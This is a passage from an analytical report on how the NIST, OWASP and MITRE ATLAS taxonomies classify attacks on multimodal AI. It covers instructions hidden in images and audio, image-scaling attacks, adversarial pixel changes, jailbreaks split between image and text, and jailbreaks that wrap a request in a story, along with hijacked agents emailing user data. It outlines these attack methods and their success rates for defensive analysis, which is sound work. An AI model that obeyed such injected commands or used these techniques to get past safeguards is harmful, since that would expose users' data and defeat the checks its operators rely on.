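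The most accurate record of the hijacked agent would use both lists, because the LLM list's Prompt Injection category describes how the command got in, and its Excessive Agency category explains why a program for reading email was able to send it. An analyst whose database has room for only one category should use the agentic list, because the model acted. Respan notes that OWASP advises people to read both lists instead of picking one, which is good advice for planning defences but doesn't help that analyst.

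The boundary between the LLM and agentic lists is also less firm than the words "component" and "actor" suggest. The LLM list's Prompt Injection entry covers memory and agents, and its third entry, Excessive Agency, is largely about tools and permissions. Two analysts could reasonably disagree about which list the email case belongs on. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that agents had become the norm by 2026, so this ambiguity probably affects many of the most important cases.

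Mend.io suggests starting with the system's abilities instead of the lists. A team would ask whether each AI component can use tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can change. The same picture could then lead to different entries in two applications. That difference is easier to defend than NIST's treatment of the fake watch, where the label could depend on the length of the assistant's answer. An agent that can send email needs tighter permissions, which wouldn't help a program that can only write a summary.

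## How does MITRE ATLAS record an attack that uses several modalities?

MITRE ATLAS breaks an attack into steps and gives each step a numbered label. A command in a photograph usually gets the same label as a command in typed text, so readers have to check the written account of the case to learn that a photograph was involved. ATLAS gives more detail about how an attack unfolds than the NIST taxonomy or the OWASP list does, but it has no obvious way to record two inputs that are dangerous only in combination.

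### Goals, means and case studies

ATLAS has the same layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Its main categories are tactics, the goals an attacker pursues at each stage, such as getting in, avoiding detection or stealing data. The July 2026 release lists 16 tactics and links 14 of them to counterparts in ATT&CK (MITRE, 2026). The other two are AI Model Access, which covers how much of the model an attacker can reach, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as building a stand-in model to practise on. According to CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*, a threat model built around computers and networks is no help with these two.

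Techniques are ways of reaching a goal, and some have narrower sub-techniques. For example, LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) has the sub-techniques Direct, Indirect and Triggered. Triggered covers commands that stay inactive until a user's action or a system event activates them. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived summary of the May 2026 data, counts 101 techniques, and CyberDefenders counts about 170 including sub-techniques.

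ATLAS also has mitigations (defences) and case studies, which describe particular attacks step by step. EC-Council counted 35 mitigations and 57 case studies in August 2026. Since October 2021, the technique pages have shown examples from the case studies (MITRE, 2021), so an engineer who looks up a technique can also read how someone used it.

MITRE labels each technique with the kinds of system it concerns: Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI or Enterprise. The Enterprise label covers steps such as phishing and buying web domains. The entries on prompt injection, adversarial data, evasion and external harms have no similar label for modality. A team therefore can't pick out the techniques that work through sound the way it can pick out those that apply to agents.

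### What the maturity labels show

MITRE added a maturity label to every technique in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised test attack) or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system.

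The labels matter more now that people can filter by them. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents the filter as a way to prioritise between emerging and mature threats.

The filter can mislead readers about Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, one of the clearest multimodal entries. MITRE added it in April 2026 to cover fake images, voices and video that impersonate someone the victim trusts. MITRE rates it only Feasible in the July release, although the entry cites several real cases. One is a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, apparently from the same video-call fraud that Marchal and colleagues recorded.

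The definition of Realized may explain why MITRE does not give that rating to phishing with a cloned voice. It requires an attack on an AI-enabled system, and the fraudsters who targeted Arup deceived a person. But MITRE rates the parent technique, Phishing, as Realized, and phishing also deceives people. A bank that filters for Realized techniques would therefore see Phishing but miss the cloned-voice version.

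The labels also don't distinguish between modalities. Indirect prompt injection is rated Demonstrated, and its description covers both text and multimedia. A demonstration with text on a web page would justify that rating even if nobody had made the attack work with a recording. A team has to read the case studies to find out which formats attackers or testers have used.

### Which entries mention images, audio or video

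In the July release, the entries most likely to cover a multimodal attack differ widely in how much they say about formats.

| Entry | Images, audio or video in its description | System label | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection: Direct | None | Generative, Agentic | Realized |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | "Multimedia" from databases or websites | Generative, Agentic | Demonstrated |
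| Craft Adversarial Data | An altered image that a classifier gets wrong | Predictive | Realized |
| Evade AI Model | Deepfakes that fool a model expecting authentic data | Predictive | Realized |
| Physical Countermeasures | Patterns on stickers or T-shirts, lasers aimed at sensors | Enterprise | Demonstrated |
| Resource-Intensive Queries | Inputs that make vision and language models waste energy | Predictive, Generative, Agentic | Feasible |
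| Deepfake-Assisted Phishing | Synthetic images, audio and video | Enterprise | Feasible |
| External Harms | None | All four | Realized |

ATLAS's description of indirect prompt injection covers "multimedia", so it includes a command in a picture on a web page. The term doesn't distinguish printed words from a pattern of pixels, or a picture from a recording. If the attacker has concealed the command, an analyst can add ATLAS's separate technique for prompt obfuscation.

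The entry on jailbreaks mostly describes text attacks. MITRE defines a jailbreak as getting a language model to override its safety behaviour and produce what it should withhold, which a doctored image could do. But the nine common strategies in the entry are all ways of wording a request, such as role-play, fiction, translation, or ending the prompt with "sure". MITRE presents the list as incomplete, so it doesn't exclude image-based jailbreaks, but a tester who used it as a checklist would never try them.

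Images feature more prominently in the entries on adversarial data, but Craft Adversarial Data, all five of its sub-techniques, and Evade AI Model carry only the Predictive AI label. MITRE's description of evasion fits the doctored photograph of the fake watch well, since the alteration prevents the shopping assistant from correctly identifying what the picture shows. But the assistant is a generative model, and an analyst who looked only at techniques labelled for generative AI would find neither entry.

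This is much the same gap as in the NIST index, and here it looks like an oversight. Another ATLAS technique, Erode AI Model Integrity, covers attackers who use adversarial inputs to degrade a model's performance until people lose confidence in it. MITRE applies that technique to generative and agentic systems as well as predictive ones. If adversarial inputs can erode trust in a generative model over months, they can also fool it in a single attack. MITRE could fix this by adding two labels to the existing entries, without creating a new technique.

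ATLAS does better on attacks that start in the physical world. Physical Environment Access covers attackers who influence a model by changing what its cameras or microphones pick up. An analyst could combine it with prompt injection to classify a command on a road sign, or with Craft Adversarial Data to classify a printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from a detector. Either combination distinguishes the attack from one delivered in an uploaded file, but NIST's and OWASP's identifiers for prompt injection can't. The distinction is useful because a company can scan its uploads but can't control what appears in the street.

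### One attack as a chain of techniques

MITRE ATLAS can record an attack as a chain of techniques, since an attack rarely needs only one. In the entry on deepfake phishing, MITRE describes a sequence in which the attacker obtains a generative AI tool, generates the deepfake, and uses it in a phishing campaign, often alongside emails or text messages. If the victim sends money, an analyst can add Financial Harm, a sub-technique of External Harms. The chain then covers the fake video, the email and the payment as parts of one attack, which a single label could not do.

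An analyst can also use a chain of ATLAS techniques to record the attack in which a screenshot tells an assistant to forward a user's emails. The model reads the command (LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect), and the assistant uses its access to the mailbox (AI Agent Tool Invocation). It then sends the messages to the attacker (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation), and the user suffers the loss (External Harms: User Harm). If the assistant also stores the command for later, the analyst can add AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory. With OWASP, the analyst would need entries from two lists to describe the same attack.

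Chains also help defenders decide where to intervene. In February 2026 MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that the team drew the incidents as attack flows and identified chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. In the email case, one possible chokepoint is the assistant's permission to send messages, a kind of permission OWASP advises developers to restrict.

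### Harmless apart, harmful together

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a bomb and types "How do I make this?" The model should refuse because of the combination of photograph and question. The same question about a photograph of a cake would be harmless, and so would asking what colour the bomb is.

An ATLAS chain is a poor fit for a request split between a photograph and a typed question, because each link is supposed to be an attacker's action that advances the attack. Neither uploading the photograph nor typing the question is an attack by itself, so an analyst has no technique to enter for either. If the user was trying to get around the model's safeguards, the sensible choice is to treat the pair as one step and label it LLM Jailbreak. That label correctly records the user's goal but omits the split between modalities, which an engineer would need to know about to see why separate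 image and text filters both passed the request.

Drawing the attack as a branching diagram instead of a line would help a little, because the photograph and the question could be two boxes that lead into a third. But the analyst would still need names for the first two boxes, and ATLAS has names for attackers' actions, not for the ordinary inputs they combine.

A case study's written steps can explain this in a sentence, but nobody can count or filter sentences the way they can with techniques. If ten case studies described requests split between a picture and a question, a search by technique would return them mixed in with every other jailbreak.

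MITRE could solve the problem without abandoning chains. Its jailbreak entry already includes multi-turn escalation, in which a user begins with innocent prompts and moves gradually towards forbidden content, and MITRE treats the whole sequence as one jailbreak strategy. It could treat a request divided between modalities the same way, as another strategy in the list or, if analysts need to count such cases, as a sub-technique with its own number.

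### Agents have grown faster than modalities

ATLAS has grown quickly, particularly since autumn 2025. The launch figures come from MITRE's release notes (2021), and the September 2025 figures come from the release that introduced the maturity labels. The last row combines the May 2026 technique counts with EC-Council's August count of case studies.

| Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
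|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| Mid-2026 | 101 | about 70 | 57 |

The total number of techniques and sub-techniques therefore rose by about half between September 2025 and May 2026, partly because MITRE moved to a faster, monthly release schedule in 2026. Cunningham and Dotter say a project with 16 outside organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks, helped produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They single out agents and language models as the areas where coverage expanded, and don't mention images, audio or video.

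Much of the work on agents came from Zenity, which sells agent security. In the September 2025 release, MITRE and Zenity added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, such as poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and stealing data through its tools. Zenity describes five more in the first update of 2026. Of the 20 entries' names, 15 include "AI Agent" and none includes a modality. In late 2025 MITRE also added a tactic, Lateral Movement, for attackers who spread from one part of a system to another. In its description, MITRE singles out agents as attractive targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

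Only one of the 20, AI Agent Clickbait, has an obvious visual element. It covers web pages that lure an AI browser into clicking a link or copying malicious code. Zenity includes "visual cues" among the things an attacker can exploit, but its main example is an instruction hidden in a page's metadata, which is text. ATLAS added Deepfake-Assisted Phishing separately, in April, and its victims are people rather than models.

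These counts don't prove that multimodal attacks are being neglected. Agent entries cover what happens after an attacker has gained influence over an agent, and most of that is the same whether the attacker used an image or text. Putting agents first also makes sense because an agent that can delete files or send money can do more damage than a chatbot. But the new entries add little detail about how a hostile image or recording gains influence over an agent.

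### Is Cisco's criticism fair?

In December 2025 Cisco, which has its own framework, argued that ATLAS had gaps on multimodal attacks and relied on documented attacks. The claim about gaps is only partly right if it means that ATLAS has no category for multimodal attacks. Indirect prompt injection explicitly includes multimedia, the definition of a jailbreak doesn't depend on format, and MITRE has since added an entry on deepfake phishing. Cisco's criticism is stronger if it means that the labels don't tell an engineer enough. A printed command and a pixel pattern can get the same label, and an adversarial image aimed at a generative model doesn't fit neatly under any of the system labels.

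The second point is true, but the evidence rule can't be the main reason for the gap. Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS*, a directory entry, describes the knowledge base as drawing on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams. The Feasible label requires less, only that an attack has succeeded in a research setting. Plenty of published multimodal attacks would meet that standard, including many in the survey by Jain and colleagues. MITRE could add more specific entries for many of these attacks without relaxing its rule.

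There is a strong case for keeping the rule. A defender can test against a technique that someone has already carried out, and can compare a new incident with the recorded steps. If MITRE accepted every plausible idea, ATLAS could fill up with combinations of modalities that nobody had made work, and security teams would spend time on them instead of on attacks already in use. The maturity labels would also be meaningless without evidence.

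Because ATLAS relies on documented attacks, it can reflect where people have looked as much as where the danger is. If companies log typed prompts but discard uploaded audio, they will document more injections through text, and the next company will have more case studies about text to plan around. Monthly releases get documented attacks into ATLAS sooner, but they don't help with attacks that nobody documented.

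MITRE has also made it easier for outsiders to propose techniques and case studies through its website. Cisco, or anyone else with evidence of an attack that ATLAS describes poorly, could submit that evidence and ask for a more precise entry.

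## How well do the three schemes classify attacks that cross modalities?

All three schemes have a place for nearly every published cross-modal attack, but they are worse at separating one attack from another because their labels rarely show how an input misled the model. This problem appears in recent research on four families of attack: readable instructions in images, imperceptible changes to images, requests divided between text and image, and commands or disguised requests in sound.

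### Instructions that a model reads in a picture

Vision-language models learn to read signs and screenshots because users want them to, and attackers can exploit this ability by writing instructions in pictures. *FigStep* (Gong and colleagues, 2023) was an early example. As *PolyJailbreak* (2025) describes it, the user puts a forbidden request in an image and types only harmless text around it.

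A model can read an instruction in an image without following it. In a small experiment with photographs of a tiger, *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) found that every model tested could report the words written on the picture, but only the larger models, including Llava-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4o, carried out the instruction. Being better at following instructions apparently made those models easier to hijack.

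Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, wrote commands on everyday photographs and sent the photographs to GPT-4-turbo. Conspicuous purple text made the model output the attacker's phrase in 73% to 100% of attempts, depending on the wording. Text designed to be hard for people to notice succeeded in at most 64% of attempts, because faint or small letters are also harder for the model to read. These rates probably overstate the danger to a real application, because GPT-4-turbo is an old model and the photographs came with no typed request to compete with the command.

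Text can also be illegible until the system resizes the image. Many applications shrink images before the model processes them. Shrinking merges neighbouring pixels, so a pattern that looks like leaves or woven cloth at full size can turn into letters at a smaller one. Quiring and colleagues analysed image-scaling attacks in 2020, but such attacks were usually designed to change which object a model recognised. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used scaling to deliver a sentence to the model.

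The study paired 30 hidden instructions with 10 scenes to make 300 images. It showed each image to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash at 512 by 512 pixels and again at 64 by 64, and asked what text it contained. An attack counted as a success only if the model missed the instruction in the large version and reported it in the small one. The average success rate was 58.75%, and the four models ranged from 54.33% to 62.67%.

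The effect depends heavily on how far the picture shrinks. The average fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. The main test also measured whether models read the hidden instruction, not whether they obeyed it. When Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages, an agent running on Gemini-3-Flash noticed the instruction in 67.67% of cases but acted on it in only 4.00%. For GPT-4o the figures were 30.33% and 3.67%. Both action rates were about two percentage points above the baseline. The attack can work, but it mostly threatens systems that shrink images severely and then act on the text in them.

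Blurring, recompressing or resampling the images made almost no difference: in a separate test, attacks succeeded 67% to 69% of the time, against 68% with no defence. A detector that reads the text at full size and in nine smaller versions, and rejects the image if words appear only in the small ones, worked better. It cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 clean images. After attackers adapted to it for one round, it still cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. Extracting text from images is therefore a sensible fix for this family of attacks, provided that the defender reads the text at the sizes the model might see.

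### Pictures altered to change what the model sees

An adversarial example can mislead a model without containing any words. The altered pixels push the model's internal vectors towards those of a different picture. In the panda example the attacker only needed a wrong answer. Here the attacker usually has a particular answer in mind, $Y_{\text{target}}$, and looks for the change $\delta$ that brings the model's output closest to it:

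$$\min_{\delta} \; L(F(X+\delta),\, Y_{\text{target}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

Jain and colleagues explain that image encoders often inherit this weakness from their underlying vision models. The attacker doesn't need access to the target model, because different encoders represent pictures in similar ways and an image that fools several open models often fools a closed one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues applied the idea to multimodal chat models in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023).

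*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports one of the strongest recent attacks. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of pictures and altered one picture in each pair so that a model would describe the other. They tested the altered pictures on three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The attack succeeded in 66.7% of cases on average, 21.5 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

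The success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes results under a strict rule that requires the model's description to score at least 0.9 out of 1 for similarity to the target. Under that rule, the best attack succeeded only 3.3% to 15.0% of the time. That was a different attack on somewhat older models, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that attackers can often pull a description towards another picture but can seldom control it exactly.

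Partial control is enough for someone who only wants to hide something. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested altered images on models acting as content moderators. GPT-5.5's average detection rate across four categories of forbidden image fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. Extra reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In one example, an altered image fooled GPT-5.5 when the model reasoned at high effort but not when it answered directly.

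Text extraction doesn't help here, so developers usually rely on adversarial training to make the encoder more robust.

The two kinds of image attack can also be combined. In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) added small pixel changes to images that contained written instructions, and tested the images on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL. The changes made degraded text readable again and made the models refuse less often. An analyst who had to classify such an image as either "written text" or "pixel pattern" would leave out part of why the attack works.

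### Requests divided between text and image

An attacker can split a forbidden request between an image and text, exploiting the model's need to combine the two to answer. *PolyJailbreak* describes an earlier method, Multi-Modal Linkage, in which the attacker spreads the harmful intent across both inputs and the model reconstructs it while writing its answer.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) starts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The researchers replaced up to four revealing words in each request with placeholders and used pictures to supply their meaning. For example, a request for chop shops in Los Angeles that sell stolen cars became a request to list $X_1$ in Los Angeles for selling $X_2$. The researchers built four attacks this way and ran a text-only counterpart of each. The comparison matters because a model may guess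 a missing word from the rest of the sentence, in which case the picture contributed little.

*UniSAFE* also tests this weakness by putting part of a harmful instruction in the image and the rest in the prompt. The model reads both parts correctly, so a better text reader or a more robust encoder would not solve the problem.

### Commands and disguised requests in sound

Two different attacks use sound. In one, a stranger plants a command in a recording or in background sound while someone else is using the assistant. In the other, the user speaks a forbidden request in a form that the model fails to refuse.

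Planted commands are older than language models. DolphinAttack used ultrasound, which people can't hear, to control conventional voice assistants. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacking a generative model differs from making a speech recogniser mistranscribe audio, because the attacker has to steer an open-ended answer without knowing what the user will ask.

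Researchers altered recordings so that the changes sounded like natural echo and tested them on 13 audio-language models. They tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour, ranging from refusing ordinary requests to misusing tools. Average success rates were between 79% and 96%, even with user requests that the researchers hadn't used when making the recordings. These rates apply to an attacker who knows the model's design and parameters. Still, commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure also carried out unauthorised actions, including emailing a user's information.

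In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed a weaker attacker who knows nothing about the model's internals and plays a command while the user is talking. They tested 11 agents on 2,160 audio samples they had made using ten attack methods in eight scenarios, such as managing money or controlling a smart home. Gemini 3 Pro followed the planted command 69.10% of the time on average. The tools were simulated, so a product that asks for confirmation before a payment could do better.

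Liu and colleagues propose a defence that separates the overlapping sounds and checks whether the command comes from the same speaker as the rest of the request. It detected attacks with up to 96% accuracy but raised more false alarms when many people were talking at once, which families may find a serious drawback in a kitchen speaker.

Speech can also help users get forbidden content. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) compares typed and spoken versions of jailbreaks that wrap a request in a story. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, GPT-4o Realtime complied with 44.42% of the typed versions and 57.88% of the spoken ones. On JailbreakBench, another such set, the rate rose from 40.00% to 66.67%. Qwen2.5-Omni, however, complied slightly less often with speech.

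A model's training seems to matter more than whether a request is spoken or written. In *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of audio models, GPT-4o Audio refused 99.4% of a set of spoken jailbreaks and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53.3%. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had patched this attack. Systems that transcribed the speech and passed the text to GPT-4o refused about 98% to 99%, so the transcript was nearly always enough for the model to recognise these requests.

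*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) separates text jailbreaks read aloud from attacks that alter the sound, such as its pitch, speed, accent or emotional tone. Transcribing the audio should often help defend against both, because the forbidden words still appear in the transcript even if they are pronounced strangely. Transcription fails if the alteration also confuses the transcriber, or if the harmful meaning is in the tone.

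### Seven cases under three schemes

The table splits some of the four families because a stranger's attack and a user's attack can get different labels even when they look identical. Each ATLAS label is the closest match for its case, and the last column gives a defence aimed at how the input works.

| Case | NIST | OWASP 2026 | ATLAS | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's command written in a picture | .015 Indirect Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | AML.T0051.001 Indirect | Read out the text at several sizes |
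| User's forbidden request written in a picture | .018 Prompt Injection, with goal .04 Misuse | LLM01 | AML.T0054 LLM Jailbreak | Read out the text at several sizes |
| Altered picture that causes a false description | .02 Integrity, with no specific number | LLM01, or LLM07 Misinformation | AML.T0043 Craft Adversarial Data | Robust encoder |
| Altered picture that gets past a moderator | .025 Black-box Evasion | LLM01 | AML.T0043 | Robust encoder |
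| Request divided between text and picture | .018, with goal .04 | LLM01 | AML.T0054 | Check both inputs together |
| Stranger's command in sound | .015 | LLM01 | AML.T0051.001 | Separate the voices and check the speaker |
| User's disguised spoken request | .018, with goal .04 | LLM01 | AML.T0054 | Transcribe and filter |

OWASP covers the cases best because its definition of prompt injection is broad enough to include all seven. According to a note on a vulnerability site run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, OWASP treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection, so user requests for forbidden content fit too. NIST has a specific number for every case except the false description, which falls between evasion and prompt injection. ATLAS covers all seven only if the analyst ignores the "Predictive AI" label on Craft Adversarial Data.

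The ATLAS column also looks more consistent than it would be in practice. PromptRiskDB's page *Direct*, which reproduces MITRE's entry for AML.T0051.000, includes users who misuse a model to generate harmful content. A user's disguised request therefore fits both Direct and LLM Jailbreak. Two careful analysts could give it different ATLAS numbers, and recording both would add a label but no information about the picture or the sound.

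Counting the pairs of cases that each scheme separates gives a rough measure of how well it distinguishes attacks that need different defences. The seven cases make 21 pairs, and in 19 of these the two cases need different defences. NIST and ATLAS each separate 15 of the 19. OWASP separates none of them if an analyst uses LLM01 throughout.

But NIST and ATLAS separate those 15 pairs because the attackers have different roles, or because one input makes a request and the other only misleads. The four pairs they fail to separate differ only in how the request arrives. A stranger's command gets the same label in a picture as in a sound, and a user's forbidden request gets the same label whether the user writes it in a picture, splits it between picture and text, or speaks it. NIST and ATLAS therefore distinguish how attacks use modalities no better than OWASP does. A different selection of cases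 would change the totals but would probably not change this result, because none of these labels depends on the format.

### The divided request, step by step

In the earlier example, a user sends a photograph of a bomb and asks, "How do I make this?" A sensible image filter might allow the photograph, because people have good reasons to ask about pictures of bombs, such as checking a news photograph. Comparing this request with three others shows why separate filters for text and images can't solve the problem.

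| Picture | "What colour is this?" | "How do I make this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Answer | Answer |
| Bomb | Answer | Refuse |

An image filter has to treat both bomb requests alike, so it either allows the dangerous one or blocks the harmless one. A text filter has the same problem with the two requests to make something. Making either filter more accurate won't help, because the information it needs is in the other input.

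*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) uses groups of four cases built this way, each pairing a safe or hazardous scene with a request to observe or act. Any rule that uses only one input can rank the unsafe case first in at most 50% of groups, because it always leaves two cases tied. A simple classifier using a model's internal vectors for the combined input ranked it first in 95.8%. The vectors therefore contained most of the information the model needed to refuse, although the model may not use it.

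The same researchers found that some existing tests don't require a joint check. MOSSBench pairs the same photographs with both harmless and harmful prompts. When the researchers replaced every photograph with a blank grey image, a classifier still scored 0.96 to 0.98 at telling the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A guard model could do well on such a test while ignoring the pictures, and a company that relied on the result would be unprepared for the bomb question.

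A joint check that needs little compute would add a suspicion score for the picture to one for the text. It would classify every pair in the cake-and-bomb table correctly, because only the dangerous request scores on both the picture and the text. But it would also block harmless pairs whose parts both look alarming, such as a still from a war film and a question about how the hero blows up the bridge.

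Guards that examine both inputs together have trouble with such pairs too. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) reports a test of six guards on 428 harmless pairs in which the image or the prompt may look unsafe by itself. The best guard wrongly flagged 182 of them (42.52%). Joint checking is the right kind of repair for divided requests, but this result suggests that it also flags many harmless ones.

Suppose the model has answered a divided request and an analyst has to record the case. The labels .018 with goal .04, LLM01 and AML.T0054 are all correct. But an engineer who receives only these labels could spend a month improving the text filter, which would have no effect on this request.

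If the user was a worried parent who had found the object in a teenager's bedroom and phrased the question badly, there was no attack. Vassilev and colleagues would therefore treat the case as out of scope, even though the model made the same mistake and the same joint check would catch it.

Some safety benchmarks already have categories for what these labels leave out. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) uses "Composite-Unsafe" for a safe image and a safe text that are harmful together, and has separate categories for cases where only the image, only the text, or both are unsafe. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts its test sets by similar combinations.

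A security scheme could borrow that distinction, but analysts would have to agree on what counts as a safe image. An analyst who considers a photograph of a bomb safe would call the example composite, while one who considers it unsafe on its own would call it image-only. The second analyst might then recommend a stricter image filter, which would also block the harmless question about colour. A written rule with examples would reduce such disagreements, though probably not eliminate them.

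### Labels that don't match the repairs

An engineer can't tell from a report labelled .018 with goal .04 whether to extract text from pictures, check inputs together, or improve transcription and refusal training for speech.

The distinction matters even if a single guard model handles text, images and sound. Such a guard would simplify the engineer's work, but its developers still have to decide which examples to train it on, and they can't find its weak points in a record where every failure has the same label.

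The opposite mistake, separating attacks that share a defense, also happens. NIST gives the seller's photograph of the fake watch its general integrity label and classes an altered photograph that gets past a moderator as black-box evasion (.025). The same robust encoder would help with both, but a team that searched its records for .025 would find only the moderation failures and could underestimate the encoder's value. ATLAS does better here because Craft Adversarial Data describes both.

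Text in images is a less clear example. NIST and ATLAS give different labels to a stranger's command and a user's forbidden request, but the defences against both begin by extracting the text. A filter for the first then has to recognise commands the user never gave, while a filter for the second has to recognise forbidden content. Separate labels are reasonable here, as long as someone notices that both defences need the same text reader.

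### When a shared label is right

Supporters of broad categories can reasonably reply that an attack's format is incidental if attacks succeed because a model receives instructions and data through one channel. A scheme that labeled each format separately would then obscure the common cause, and developers might defend against image, audio and video attacks one at a time without fixing the underlying weakness. Jain and colleagues reject classification by modality partly because the same attack can appear in several modalities and would be scattered among them.

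The reply depends on the attacks really sharing a cause. One way to test this is to imagine a model that always knows which instructions come from its user and obeys only those, and ask which attacks would still succeed.

- **Instructions in a picture** would fail if a stranger wrote them. A forbidden request that the user wrote in a picture could still succeed, because the model would rightly recognise it as the user's own.
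- **An altered picture** would usually still succeed, because it gives no instruction. The model misperceives the watch and then follows its real instructions faithfully. The exception is a pixel pattern that works as a command.
- **A divided request** would still succeed, because both halves come from the user. The model knows whose request it is and fails to see that it should refuse.
- **Sound** would give the same split as writing in pictures. A stranger's planted command would fail, and the user's own disguised request could succeed.

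The reply therefore holds for commands that strangers place in images or sound, but not for divided requests, users' disguised requests or most altered pictures. Jain and colleagues likewise trace attacks on multimodal models to several weaknesses, of which mixing instructions with data is only one. These weaknesses include failures in how a model processes a single modality, combines modalities and follows instructions.

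Even strangers' commands, which have the same cause in either format, may not have the same fix. Limiting what an assistant may do reduces the damage in both, but teaching it which inputs to obey is harder for sound than for pictures. A developer could tell an assistant never to take orders from pictures, though this would annoy users who photograph a handwritten to-do list and want help with it. The developer of a voice assistant can't make the same rule about sound, because users give their orders by speech. As Chen and colleagues point out, a recording can be both data and instruction. A company that adopted the rule for pictures might close its reports under .015 even though its assistant could still take orders from a stranger's voice.

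## Can a taxonomy classify attacks that exploit abilities nobody planned?

A taxonomy can usually classify an attack that exploits an unplanned ability if the attacker wants something familiar, such as a wrong label or a forbidden answer. Classification is harder when the ability makes a different kind of harm possible. A stalker who asks a chatbot where a woman took a photograph may learn her address without breaking into anything, and no category in the NIST, OWASP or MITRE taxonomies fits this well.

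### What makes a capability emergent

An emergent capability is an ability that appears in a model although nobody designed or trained the model specifically for it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines the term more narrowly, as an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have. In the paper's examples, performance stays close to guessing as models grow and then rises sharply. GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers until it had 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

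Jumps like this would make risks hard to forecast, because tests on small models would not reveal them. Experts can also misjudge why a model fails. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the same test at 540 billion parameters without a significant change of architecture.

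Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come mostly from how researchers keep score. Suppose the probability $p$ that a model gets one token right rises smoothly with the model's size. If an answer has $L$ tokens and errors are independent, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L, \qquad \text{expected number of wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p).$$

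For a five-token answer, raising $p$, the probability that each token is correct, from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95 lifts accuracy on the whole answer from 3% to 33% and then 77%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 and then 0.25. The ability seems to arrive suddenly only if the researcher gives no credit for partly correct answers.

More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored one family of models by the probability it gave to the right answer, the sudden jumps in score disappeared. They also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a strict metric.

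Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact matching can hide gradual progress, but they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks. That objection is weaker than it seems, because multiple-choice questions are usually scored with one of the two all-or-nothing metrics. Still, Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists don't think the work fully dispels the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, presents both positions.

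For a taxonomy, it matters only that developers did not anticipate the ability, whichever side of this dispute is right. Wei and colleagues make this point too, noting that training does not explicitly include the tasks people later prompt models to do, and that nobody is likely to know the full range of such tasks. This holds even if the argument about metrics is correct, because an ability that improves smoothly can still surprise a developer who never thought to measure it.

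Near misses also tend to be useless to attackers. A stalker, for example, needs the right street. If a model's location guesses improved steadily from 500 kilometres off to 50 kilometres and then to 50 metres, the model would become useful to the stalker only when it reached 50 metres.

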